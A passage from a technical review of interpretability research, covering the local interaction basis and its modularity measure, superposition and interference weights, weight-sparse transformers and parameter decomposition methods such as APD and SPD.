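A graph of interactions is easier to understand if it splits into *modules*, which are groups of features that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that networks made of modules tend to have more free directions, and they use this argument to derive a measure for finding modules. Their companion paper tests this measure and the local interaction basis (LIB) on two toy problems and two language models.

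### Why separate modules leave more freedom

Moving along two free directions at once can raise the loss. For example, the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is zero on two crossing lines, so either weight can move alone from the origin without changing the loss, but moving both raises it, and the two weights still count as one parameter.

Some networks consist of two modules that run side by side, each with its own inputs and outputs. As long as the weights that could connect the modules stay at zero, the behavioural loss is a sum of one term per module. A free direction in one module then can't interfere with a free direction in the other, so the network has as many free directions as the two modules combined.

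Now suppose that module 2 also reads some variables $v_1, \dots, v_m$ inside module 1. A change to module 1's weights that preserves its own output may still alter one of these variables, and so change what module 2 does. Bushnaq and colleagues account for this by adding a penalty to module 1's loss:

$$L_{1,C} = L_1 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_x\big(v_i(\theta^*,x) - v_i(\theta,x)\big)^2.$$

With the connecting weights fixed, the effective parameter count of the whole network is twice the sum of the learning coefficients of $L_{1,C}$ and $L_2$. Each variable that module 2 reads adds a constraint, which can raise the count but not lower it. For example, suppose module 1 contains a unit with ten incoming weights, and the unit has no effect on module 1's own output. All ten weights are free if module 2 doesn't read the unit, but none are if it does.

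The argument is incomplete because it holds the connecting weights fixed, and letting them vary can create more free directions, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a ReLU unit in module 1 has incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$, and module 2 receives the unit's output through a weight $c$. If $c$ is fixed, multiplying $w$ and dividing $a$ by the same positive factor changes module 2's input, so the connection removes a free direction. If $c$ can vary, dividing it by that factor too makes the rescaling free again. Counting all three weights, the network has one free direction whether or not $c$ is zero, so modularity adds none in this example.

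Bushnaq and colleagues also make the claim only "all else equal". A particular network without modules can have a lower learning coefficient than a modular one. Networks without modules may so outnumber modular ones that the most degenerate solution usually has no modules, or real tasks may have no modular solutions with low loss. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no compelling reason why networks without modules should have an advantage. Even if they are right about the count, the claim that training prefers modular networks depends on the unproven link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

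### Adding up connections by their logarithms

Connections differ in strength, so a measure of modularity has to compare, say, one strong connection with two weak ones. Suppose module 2 reads a variable $v$ through a weight $w$, and the output responds about one for one. By the same estimate as for weights on small activations, $v$ can then move by about $\sqrt\varepsilon/w$ at a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. A connection weaker than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ hardly restricts a variable whose size is around 1. A stronger one shrinks the volume of acceptable weights by a factor of about $w/\sqrt\varepsilon$. If several connections restrict the weights independently, their factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

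$$\text{cost of the connections} = \sum_i \log\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.0001, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.01. A connection of strength 1 shrinks the volume a hundredfold, and a connection of strength 0.1 shrinks it tenfold. Two connections of strength 0.1 shrink it as much as one of strength 1, although their strengths add up to only 0.2. At a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, the logarithm of the shrinkage factor is 1.5 times as large for the two weak connections as for the strong one, so the preferred division into modules can depend on the tolerance.

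Bushnaq and colleagues express the cost as a number of lost degrees of freedom,

$$\gamma_i = \left(1 - 2\,\frac{\log w_i}{\log\varepsilon}\right)\tilde\gamma,$$

where $\tilde\gamma$ is the loss from a connection of strength 1, which they assume is about the same for every connection. For a strength of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula gives half of $\tilde\gamma$.

This formula doesn't quite match their definition of the effective parameter count, which is twice the slope of the volume curve on a log-log plot. In a given network $w_i$ is fixed, so it only divides the volume by a constant, which doesn't change the slope. Under that definition, any connection well above $\sqrt\varepsilon$ counts for the full $\tilde\gamma$. The logarithm measures how much volume the connections remove at the chosen tolerance, which is still sensible to minimize. Because real connections rarely act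 independently, Bushnaq and colleagues present the formula as a rough starting guess.

The theory suggests dividing the network into modules with the smallest total cost of connections between them. But a single module containing the whole network satisfies this trivially, because it has no outside connections. Bushnaq and colleagues instead use a standard *modularity score* in the companion paper. They replace each edge $E_{ij}$ of the interaction graph with $\log(E_{ij}/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is now the smallest edge the network needs to stay accurate. For every pair of features in the same module, the score adds their edge and subtracts the amount expected by chance, given the features' total connections. The Leiden algorithm, a fast method for dividing graphs into groups, searches for the division with the highest score.

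They would have preferred to count how many features separate one module from the rest, but this takes too much computation. They call the modularity analysis a first proof of concept.

### How the tests work

All the tests compare LIB with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. LIB starts from the same directions and then uses derivatives to discard, rotate and rescale them, so the comparison shows whether the derivatives help.

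Bushnaq and colleagues measure how sparse the interactions are by removing edges from the interaction graph. To remove the edge from feature $j$ to feature $i$, they compute the next layer twice, once normally and once with feature $j$ set to zero. They take feature $i$ from the zeroed run and all other features from the normal run. They remove as many edges as possible, starting with the smallest, while keeping the network's performance within a set margin of the original. Fewer remaining edges mean sparser interactions.

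The test assumes that an edge's size, which is computed with integrated gradients, reliably indicates its importance. If it doesn't, the test removes important edges early and makes the graph look denser than it needs to be. Setting features to zero can also produce activations that never occur in normal use.

### Modular addition

Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers, each from a different random start (or *seed*), to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Each has a single layer, with four attention heads, 512 hidden MLP units and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and all five reached 100% accuracy on the rest.

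Earlier researchers had found that such networks solve the task by representing numbers as waves, computing terms like $\cos(2\pi k(x+y)/113)$ for a few frequencies $k$, and combining the terms into an answer. A good set of features should therefore separate the frequencies, with up to two features for each.

LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that vary but have no effect. In the layer just before the output, PCA kept many such directions and LIB kept none, but running PCA after the output matrix would also remove them. The layer between attention and the MLP is a better test, because the residual stream can keep information that no later part of the network uses. Bushnaq and colleagues checked the first 25 features of each network for ones with incoming edges but no outgoing edges. They counted 14 with PCA and 3 with LIB across the five networks, although the PCA features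 they list add up to 15. They describe the inspection as rough and expect some false positives.

LIB did not reliably separate the frequencies. Bushnaq and colleagues took the ten most important features of every layer and counted those with more than 90% of their variance in a single wave. LIB and PCA tied in three networks, PCA led 16 to 14 in a fourth, and LIB led 13 to 5 in the fifth, so LIB's apparent overall advantage comes from one seed.

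To compare interactions, they counted the edges needed to keep accuracy above 99.9%. Across the attention layer, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in all five networks. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in three and more in two. They also tried the global version of the basis on one network, where it needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for the local version.

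The search for modules worked in one network, where the modules mostly matched the three main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this network because it was the simplest of the five, and that they tuned the setting that controls module size. They found less clear-cut modules in the other networks and conclude that the algorithm doesn't reliably achieve its goal. This is a weak result for the modularity measure, because the task has a known division into parts.

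### Small image classifiers

The other toy problem is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five fully connected networks on it, each with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU units. The networks classified 46.6% to 48.4% of the test images correctly, a little better than the 41% that a linear classifier gets from the raw pixels. The networks probably rely on crude cues such as hue and brightness.

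LIB gave sparser interactions than PCA between every pair of layers and with every seed. In the network examined most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Two hidden layers of 60 units each have 3,600 possible edges between them, so the network needs less than 1% of these.

The thickest edges in the graph form a path through one feature in each layer, from the pixels to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that these features distinguish animals from vehicles. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen animal scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The network's own outputs, added up over the animal classes and the vehicle classes, reach 0.946. The single LIB feature in the final layer reaches 0.932, while PCA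 spreads the distinction over several features. (The paper counts five classes of each kind, but CIFAR-10 has six animals and four vehicles.)

The label "animal" or "vehicle" explains only 54% of the feature's variance, so the feature could have served another purpose as well. Replacing its value on each image with its average over all images of the same kind (animal or vehicle) raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the replacement gives the network part of the answer, but it shows later layers use the feature as an animal–vehicle signal. The replacement also removed the other 46% of the variance, and accuracy still rose, so that part was probably mostly noise.

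### Language models

The results were much weaker for GPT-2 Small and for TinyStories-1M, a transformer with about a million parameters trained on simple children's stories.

In the middle of GPT-2 Small, a token's position in the text explains about 97% of the variance of the first four LIB features. One detects the first position, another grows steadily along the text, and the other two rise and fall in waves. PCA finds almost the same features.

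Bushnaq and colleagues could not interpret most of the other features. Feature 105, for example, responds most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names such as "Tupperware", but also to text that doesn't fit this description. The strongest examples for feature 109 are mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but none of the moderately strong examples fit this pattern. PCA features were about equally hard to interpret, so LIB's extra rotation had not made the features easier to interpret. In an informal comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues found LIB's features harder to interpret than those of *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which learn many more directions than a layer has dimensions and rebuild each activation from a few of them.

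The interaction graph was not much more informative. The edges across layer normalization were mostly one-to-one, as expected for an operation that mainly rescales its input. The position features had strong edges to most of the attention layer's outputs, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. The other edges across attention and MLP layers were too dense to interpret by hand, and the search for modules found none.

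To compare sparsity, they removed edges until the loss had risen by 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary and fairly large. In GPT-2 Small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the edges with either basis. With 768 features in each layer, that would still leave about 30,000 to 120,000 edges between two adjacent layers.

LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in most of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the differences were noisy. The paper describes LIB as slightly sparser there, while Apollo Research's summary of the work describes the gain as "not at all". In TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser in every attention and MLP layer.

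LIB may have done better on the smaller model because it works better on small models, or because it had more data. Bushnaq and colleagues computed the derivatives for TinyStories-1M on 10 million tokens and those for GPT-2 Small on 512,000, which already took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data. Even if LIB had raised the share of removable edges from about 80% to 90%, they would not have considered this enough to make a practical difference.

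### Why it failed on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues blame their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. A language model may represent many more features than this in overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*, so no choice of axes can give each feature its own axis. They say in their post about the two papers that they chose the assumption to start with the simplest version of the theory and to make a different bet from other researchers.

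This explanation fits the results. The modular addition networks need only a few frequencies and have 128 dimensions to represent them, so their features have little need to overlap. But Bushnaq and colleagues did not test a version of LIB that allows more features than dimensions, and they present the explanation as speculation.

The two independence assumptions behind the basis are another possible explanation. In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a method without these assumptions might need more features than dimensions, so the two explanations may be closely related. The choice between global and local derivatives probably matters less, since the two versions gave similar results on modular addition and TinyStories-1M.

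A commenter on the post suggested a different cause. Attention weights come from a softmax, which *saturates* when one token's score is far above the others. Small changes in the scores then hardly affect the weights, so the derivatives are close to zero even if a larger change would redirect the attention completely. A method that relies on derivatives could miss such a connection.

A respondent doubted this explanation, because averaging the derivatives along the whole path from a baseline to the actual activation had given similar results. The respondent added that two features connected only through a permanently saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit of information, which is whether the head attends, but conceded that this bit can matter a great deal. Part of the objection therefore still holds, because LIB scales and discards features according to their average squared derivative,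 which can be tiny for a switch that rarely flips but has a large effect when it does. The respondent's best guess was that language models do use sparse features that outnumber their dimensions.

Another commenter saw a tension between the argument from degeneracy, in which a network uses fewer directions in weight space than that space has dimensions, and superposition, in which it uses more directions in activation space than that space has dimensions. Both can be true, but the commenter thought this would require a rather special, and perhaps fragile, relationship between the network and its data.

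### Later attempts at sparse interactions

The LIB experiments date from May 2024. Some later methods keep the goal of sparse interactions but start from SAE features, so they can have more features than dimensions.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trains one SAE on the inputs of an MLP layer and another on its outputs. The training loss adds to the usual reconstruction error a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features. The full set of derivatives for a typical batch would have about a trillion entries. To avoid computing it, the method allows only 32 features to be active on each side per token, so each token has at most 1,024 nonzero derivatives.

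In Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty sharply reduced the number of large derivatives. With a moderate penalty, the SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs did, and their features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability. The derivatives were sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that the sparsity reflects something the models had learned.

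Their experiments also address the worry that derivatives describe only small changes. In one layer, they reduced active input features by 1, a large change given that the median value was 2.5. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the output changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. This supports using derivatives for MLP layers, but it doesn't answer the objection about saturated attention. The method handles only one MLP layer at a time.

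*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark very similar to the LIB edge test. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both LIB papers, mentored the project. The benchmark ranks the edges between two SAEs by integrated gradients, removes the weakest, and measures how much the model's predictions change as fewer edges remain. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score means sparser interactions. The benchmark compares kinds of SAE and doesn't include LIB or PCA.

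On a small transformer trained on Shakespeare, the derivative penalty lowered the total score across MLP layers by only 8.5% compared with ordinary SAEs. It helped in the middle layers but hurt in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues propose *staircase SAEs*, in which each layer's dictionary includes all the features of earlier layers, so a feature that passes through unchanged doesn't need a new copy. Across whole transformer blocks, staircase SAEs made the total score 29% worse but the score per possible edge 63% better. The results differ because staircase SAEs have many more possible edges to divide by, and Fillingham and colleagues note that adding inactive features can inflate the measure per edge. In GPT-2 Small, the improvement per possible edge was 39%. People who compared 1,000 features of each kind without knowing their source showed no clear preference.

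SAEs also lack some of LIB's invariance. An SAE minimizes the squared error of its reconstruction, so rescaling a hidden unit changes how much that unit's errors count and can change the features the SAE learns. Rotating the residual stream doesn't cause this problem for SAEs trained there, because rotation preserves lengths.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) combines SAEs with an idea close to LIB's use of derivatives. It averages the Jacobian over the data and finds the directions with the largest effect on later computation. It then reshapes the activations to emphasize these directions before training the SAE, so that the SAE uses its limited capacity on what matters downstream. The paper applies this method to Gemma-2-2B, Google's language model. LIB averages the squares of the derivatives, while this method averages the derivatives themselves. If a direction raises a later value on half of the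 inputs and lowers it equally on the other half, the plain average is zero, and the method would treat the direction as unimportant for that value.

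## Superposition and the spurious weights between features

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the local interaction basis failed on language models because of *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Overlaps between features create additional misleading weights, which remain even after a researcher has found the right features.

### Three features in a plane

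Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features along unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If the features have values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the activation is $x_1f_1 + x_2f_2 + x_3f_3$. A later layer can read feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with $f_i$. Any two of the vectors have a dot product of −1/2, so if only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, which makes all three values correct. If features 1 and 2 both have value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. ReLU sets the third to zero but leaves the first two at half their correct value.

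Superposition therefore causes little error when features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found triangles like this one among the arrangements that small ReLU networks learned.

### Connections without a purpose

Suppose a unit in the next layer should respond to feature 1 and ignore the other two. The unit has two incoming weights $r = (r_1, r_2)$, and its effective connection to feature $i$, called a *virtual weight*, is the dot product $r\cdot f_i$. With $r = (1,0)$, the virtual weights are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so features 2 and 3 seem to inhibit the unit.

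No choice of $r$ gives the intended weights of 1, 0 and 0. The three vectors add up to zero, so the three virtual weights into any unit must also add up to zero. Changing $r$ to $(1, 1/\sqrt3)$ removes the connection from feature 2, but the connection from feature 3 strengthens to −1.

With $r = (1,0)$, the apparent inhibition from feature 2 has no effect if features 1 and 2 never occur together, because ReLU would set the unit to zero anyway. If they sometimes occur together, the inhibition halves the unit's response and makes the network worse. An *interference weight* is a virtual weight that exists because features overlap and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

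Changing the coordinates of the plane doesn't remove the interference weights, because $r\cdot f_i$ stays the same when an invertible matrix multiplies the features and its inverse multiplies $r$. Interference weights are therefore invariant under the symmetries that make ordinary weights ambiguous. But writing out every virtual weight as a separate number gives a larger model with a different ambiguity. If features 1 and 2 never occur together, the −1/2 between feature 2 and the unit could be 0 or −50 without changing any output on the data.

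In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two small networks from different random starts to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them.

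### Writing out a whole model

Olah and colleagues knew which connections their toy models should learn. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic looked for interference in a trained language model, where the correct connections aren't known in advance. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. It has no normalization layers, so the connection along each path is a fixed product of matrices.

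They replaced the MLP with a *transcoder*, which predicts the MLP's output from its input using 4,096 sparse features, because the MLP's hidden units tend to respond to several unrelated things. They kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction. The rewritten model connects tokens, positions, features and *logits*, the scores the model gives each possible next token. In the table, $W_E$ holds the embeddings of the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, $W_U$ turns the residual stream into logits, and $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are the transcoder's input and output weights.

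| Connection | Product of matrices | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | $W_U W_E$ | 21 |
| Tokens to features | $W_{enc} W_E$ | 21 |
| Features to logits | $W_U W_{dec}$ | 17 |
| Tokens to logits through a head | $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ | 84 |
| Tokens to features through a head | $W_{enc} W_O W_V W_E$ | 84 |
| Attention scores between tokens | $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$ | 105 |

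The total is about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters that determine them.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it, measured as a KL divergence in nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$, the formula is

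$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2 \cdot \text{average of } s^2\,p_j(1-p_j).$$

A large weight can therefore be ineffective if it raises the score of a token that is never plausible. Suppose a source is active, with $s=1$, on 1% of the text. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.1 has an effectiveness of 0.00045 nats, while a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.0000045 nats.

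A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when it is removed. For a weight to a logit, the change in loss at one position is exactly

$$\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) \;+\; sw \text{ if } j \text{ is the correct next token}.$$

With $sw = 1$ and $p_j = 0.1$, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.065 wherever $j$ is wrong and raises it by 0.935 wherever $j$ is right. If these values hold throughout the text, the weight is helpful when $j$ follows the source more than about 6.5% of the time. Helpfulness is a more direct measure, but it takes a lot of computation for weights that don't connect directly to a logit. A single weight also usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so finding the sign of its average effect takes a lot of text.

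### Completing a word

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The model has read as far as "IN" and correctly predicts "E", although no single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the input gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". All three give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total.

The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case endings.

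The largest virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For example, the largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text lead to Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights raise the scores of Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those weights down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

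In a sample of 1,111 weights, those with the largest effect on the loss were all helpful, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the rest had almost no effect. In each family of connections, the helpful weight with the largest effect had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

### What pruning costs

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The trained model's loss on such text is 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing.

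| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept (millions) | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.00015 |
| 30% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.07 nats in loss lowers the probability of the correct token by about 7% on average. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer, severely damages the model.

A better measure of importance probably wouldn't shrink the model much further, because so many weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and counting only clear cases still left tens of percent, or tens of millions of weights. Many of these help very little. An estimated 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Reaching 99% would take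 13.6%, or about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a larger or smaller effect.

The model's 2.9 million parameters determine all of its virtual weights, so it hasn't learned 8 million separate things. The rewritten model is an inefficient description of it. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better basis, for example one that groups tokens by language or part of speech, would need far fewer weights. They conclude that removing interference isn't enough to make this model's global circuits readable.

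### Which changes leave the virtual weights alone

Like the token-to-token products described earlier, the virtual weights don't change under rotations of the residual stream or changes of basis inside an attention head. Reordering or rescaling the MLP's hidden units doesn't change them either, because the transcoder is trained only on the MLP's inputs and outputs.

All this assumes that the features stay the same. Turner and colleagues scaled each coordinate of the residual stream separately before training the transcoder, so training it again on a rotated copy of the model could produce different features. Their products are also exact only in models without normalization layers, and most language models have these layers.

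Virtual weights can still change under reparametrizations that work only for particular weights and data. If two heads always attend to the same tokens, part of one head's $W_OW_V$ can move to the other without changing the output. Effectiveness does not fix this, because it measures the effect of removing one weight at a time, and removing one of two large weights that cancel has a large effect.

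Similarly, one feature in the trained model responds to newlines in code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input. A researcher who looked only at the direct path would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position. Turner and colleagues found the cancellation by comparing the two paths on real text.

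### Training with few nonzero weights

Another answer to superposition is to split a trained network's weights into parameter components. Training a network whose weights are mostly zero can also avoid much of the problem. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models that predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer entries as training went on, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

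For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of each model that could do the task while everything else was held at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss. The circuit that determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark has 9 connections. Another circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would therefore dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability.

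Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so this method is unlikely to produce a frontier model. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, but found that the search method can produce circuits the model doesn't use. The search found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. In a pronoun task, the full model was right 81% of the time on a type of prompt the search had not used, but many of the circuits got almost none right. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

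Making a dense model sparse after training may not simplify it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that circuits in a dense image model used 7.3% of its attention heads and MLP units, and that pruning the model's weights made the circuits slightly larger.

### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether a single weight has a simple role across all of a model's training text, without searching for circuits. They remove one nonzero MLP weight, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and give the passages containing them to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions to predict where the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

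To score a function, they remove the weight everywhere except where the function predicts it matters. The *recovery* is the share of the lost performance that this restores. They then keep the weight only where the function predicts it doesn't matter, and call the restored share the *inverse*. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it in the predicted places cuts the rise to 0.0001, and keeping it only in the other places cuts it to 0.0009, the recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. A function that picked positions at random would score at most about 0.5.

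The abstract says that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have one short description of what they are used for. The detailed results don't contain that range, and they vary with the strictness of the test. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on one new sample of text, and on a stricter test that requires a reliably high average over ten samples:

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
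|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract of a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports pass rates of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the looser test. Sparse models had higher pass rates than dense ones on every version of the test, but the absolute numbers are less certain, because using a different language model to write the descriptions changed them by up to about 30 percentage points.

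The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also depend on the functions' inputs. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, but one that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83.

The comparison with dense models partly depends on parametrization. An MLP's input weights connect its hidden units to individual coordinates of the residual stream, and in a dense model those coordinates are nearly arbitrary. Even if the model used simple mechanisms, we would have no reason to expect its individual weights to reflect them. The low pass rates therefore show that a dense model's weights are hard to interpret in their original basis, but they might be readable in a better one.

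Sparse training makes some parametrizations much better than others, but it doesn't produce an invariant description either. Rotating the residual stream would fill in the zero weights, and in the models of Gao and colleagues it would also change the outputs, because each layer keeps only the largest quarter of the values it reads. Reordering units or moving a constant factor from a head's value matrix to its output matrix is still possible, but neither changes which weights are zero or how a weight scores on Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test.

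Limiting the number of nonzero weights does not rule out duplicate units, because training keeps a fixed number of them whether or not the task needs them all. Gao and colleagues found apparently redundant parts in the bracket circuit, merged them by hand, and rescaled what was left to compensate.

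## Splitting the parameters into mechanisms

Sparse training makes weights readable by building a different network, whereas *parameter decomposition* looks for a better way to divide up the weights of the network already trained. It joins the weights into one long vector $\theta^*$ and writes that vector as a sum of parameter components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each as long as $\theta^*$. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) expect a single vector in weight space to implement a fact such as "the sky is blue", even if many neurons in several layers store it. Removing that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, and only then.

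Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that should add up to the original weights (*faithfulness*). The network should need only a few of them on any input (*minimality*), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (*simplicity*). A neuron-by-neuron description is faithful, but it is unnecessarily long, and many of its parts do several unrelated jobs.

### Splitting the triangle

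The three features in a plane from the previous section show what a good decomposition looks like. A small network can store them by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. One component per column gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-\tfrac12\\0&0&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

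Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. If we multiply the other two components by any numbers $m_2$ and $m_3$ between 0 and 1, the values before the ReLU are $1$, $-m_2/2$ and $-m_3/2$, so the output is always $(1,0,0)$. We can therefore remove either or both components, fully or partly, and explain the output on this input without the interference weights of −1/2.

A singular value decomposition couldn't find these components. It gives at most as many pieces as the rank of $W$, which is two.

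### Three losses and a fixed budget

The method that Braun and colleagues proposed, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), trains the components on three losses:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithful}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{minimal}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{simple}} = \sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p.$$

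For each input $x$, APD uses the output's derivatives with respect to the weights to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It adds up the $k$ components with the largest estimated contributions to get a weight vector $\kappa(x)$, runs the network with those weights, and measures the difference $D$ from the original output. In the simplicity loss, $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the chosen components and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$. The exponent $p$ is below 1, which favours components of low rank.

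In toy networks that store 5 features in 2 dimensions or 40 features in 10, APD found a component for each column of $W$. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99, but were only 0.893 and 0.935 of the correct length in the two networks. Braun and colleagues suspect that they were too short because the penalty on singular values conflicts with the loss that matches outputs.

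A harder test used a network with one layer of 50 hidden units that approximates $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. The network has to compute more functions than it has units, so each unit takes part in several. APD found a component for each function, though some components also held part of a second function. Removing half of the components hardly changed the output as long as those for the active inputs stayed. When the 50 units were split between two layers, the components spanned both layers and mixed functions more.

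In APD, every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance, and in the toy models only a narrow range of settings worked. Gradient attributions are only first-order estimates, so APD may select the wrong components and then train them to reproduce the network's output.

### Learning what the network can do without

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the attributions and the fixed $k$. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into *subcomponents* of rank one:

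$$W^l \approx \sum_{c} u^l_c\,(v^l_c)^\top.$$

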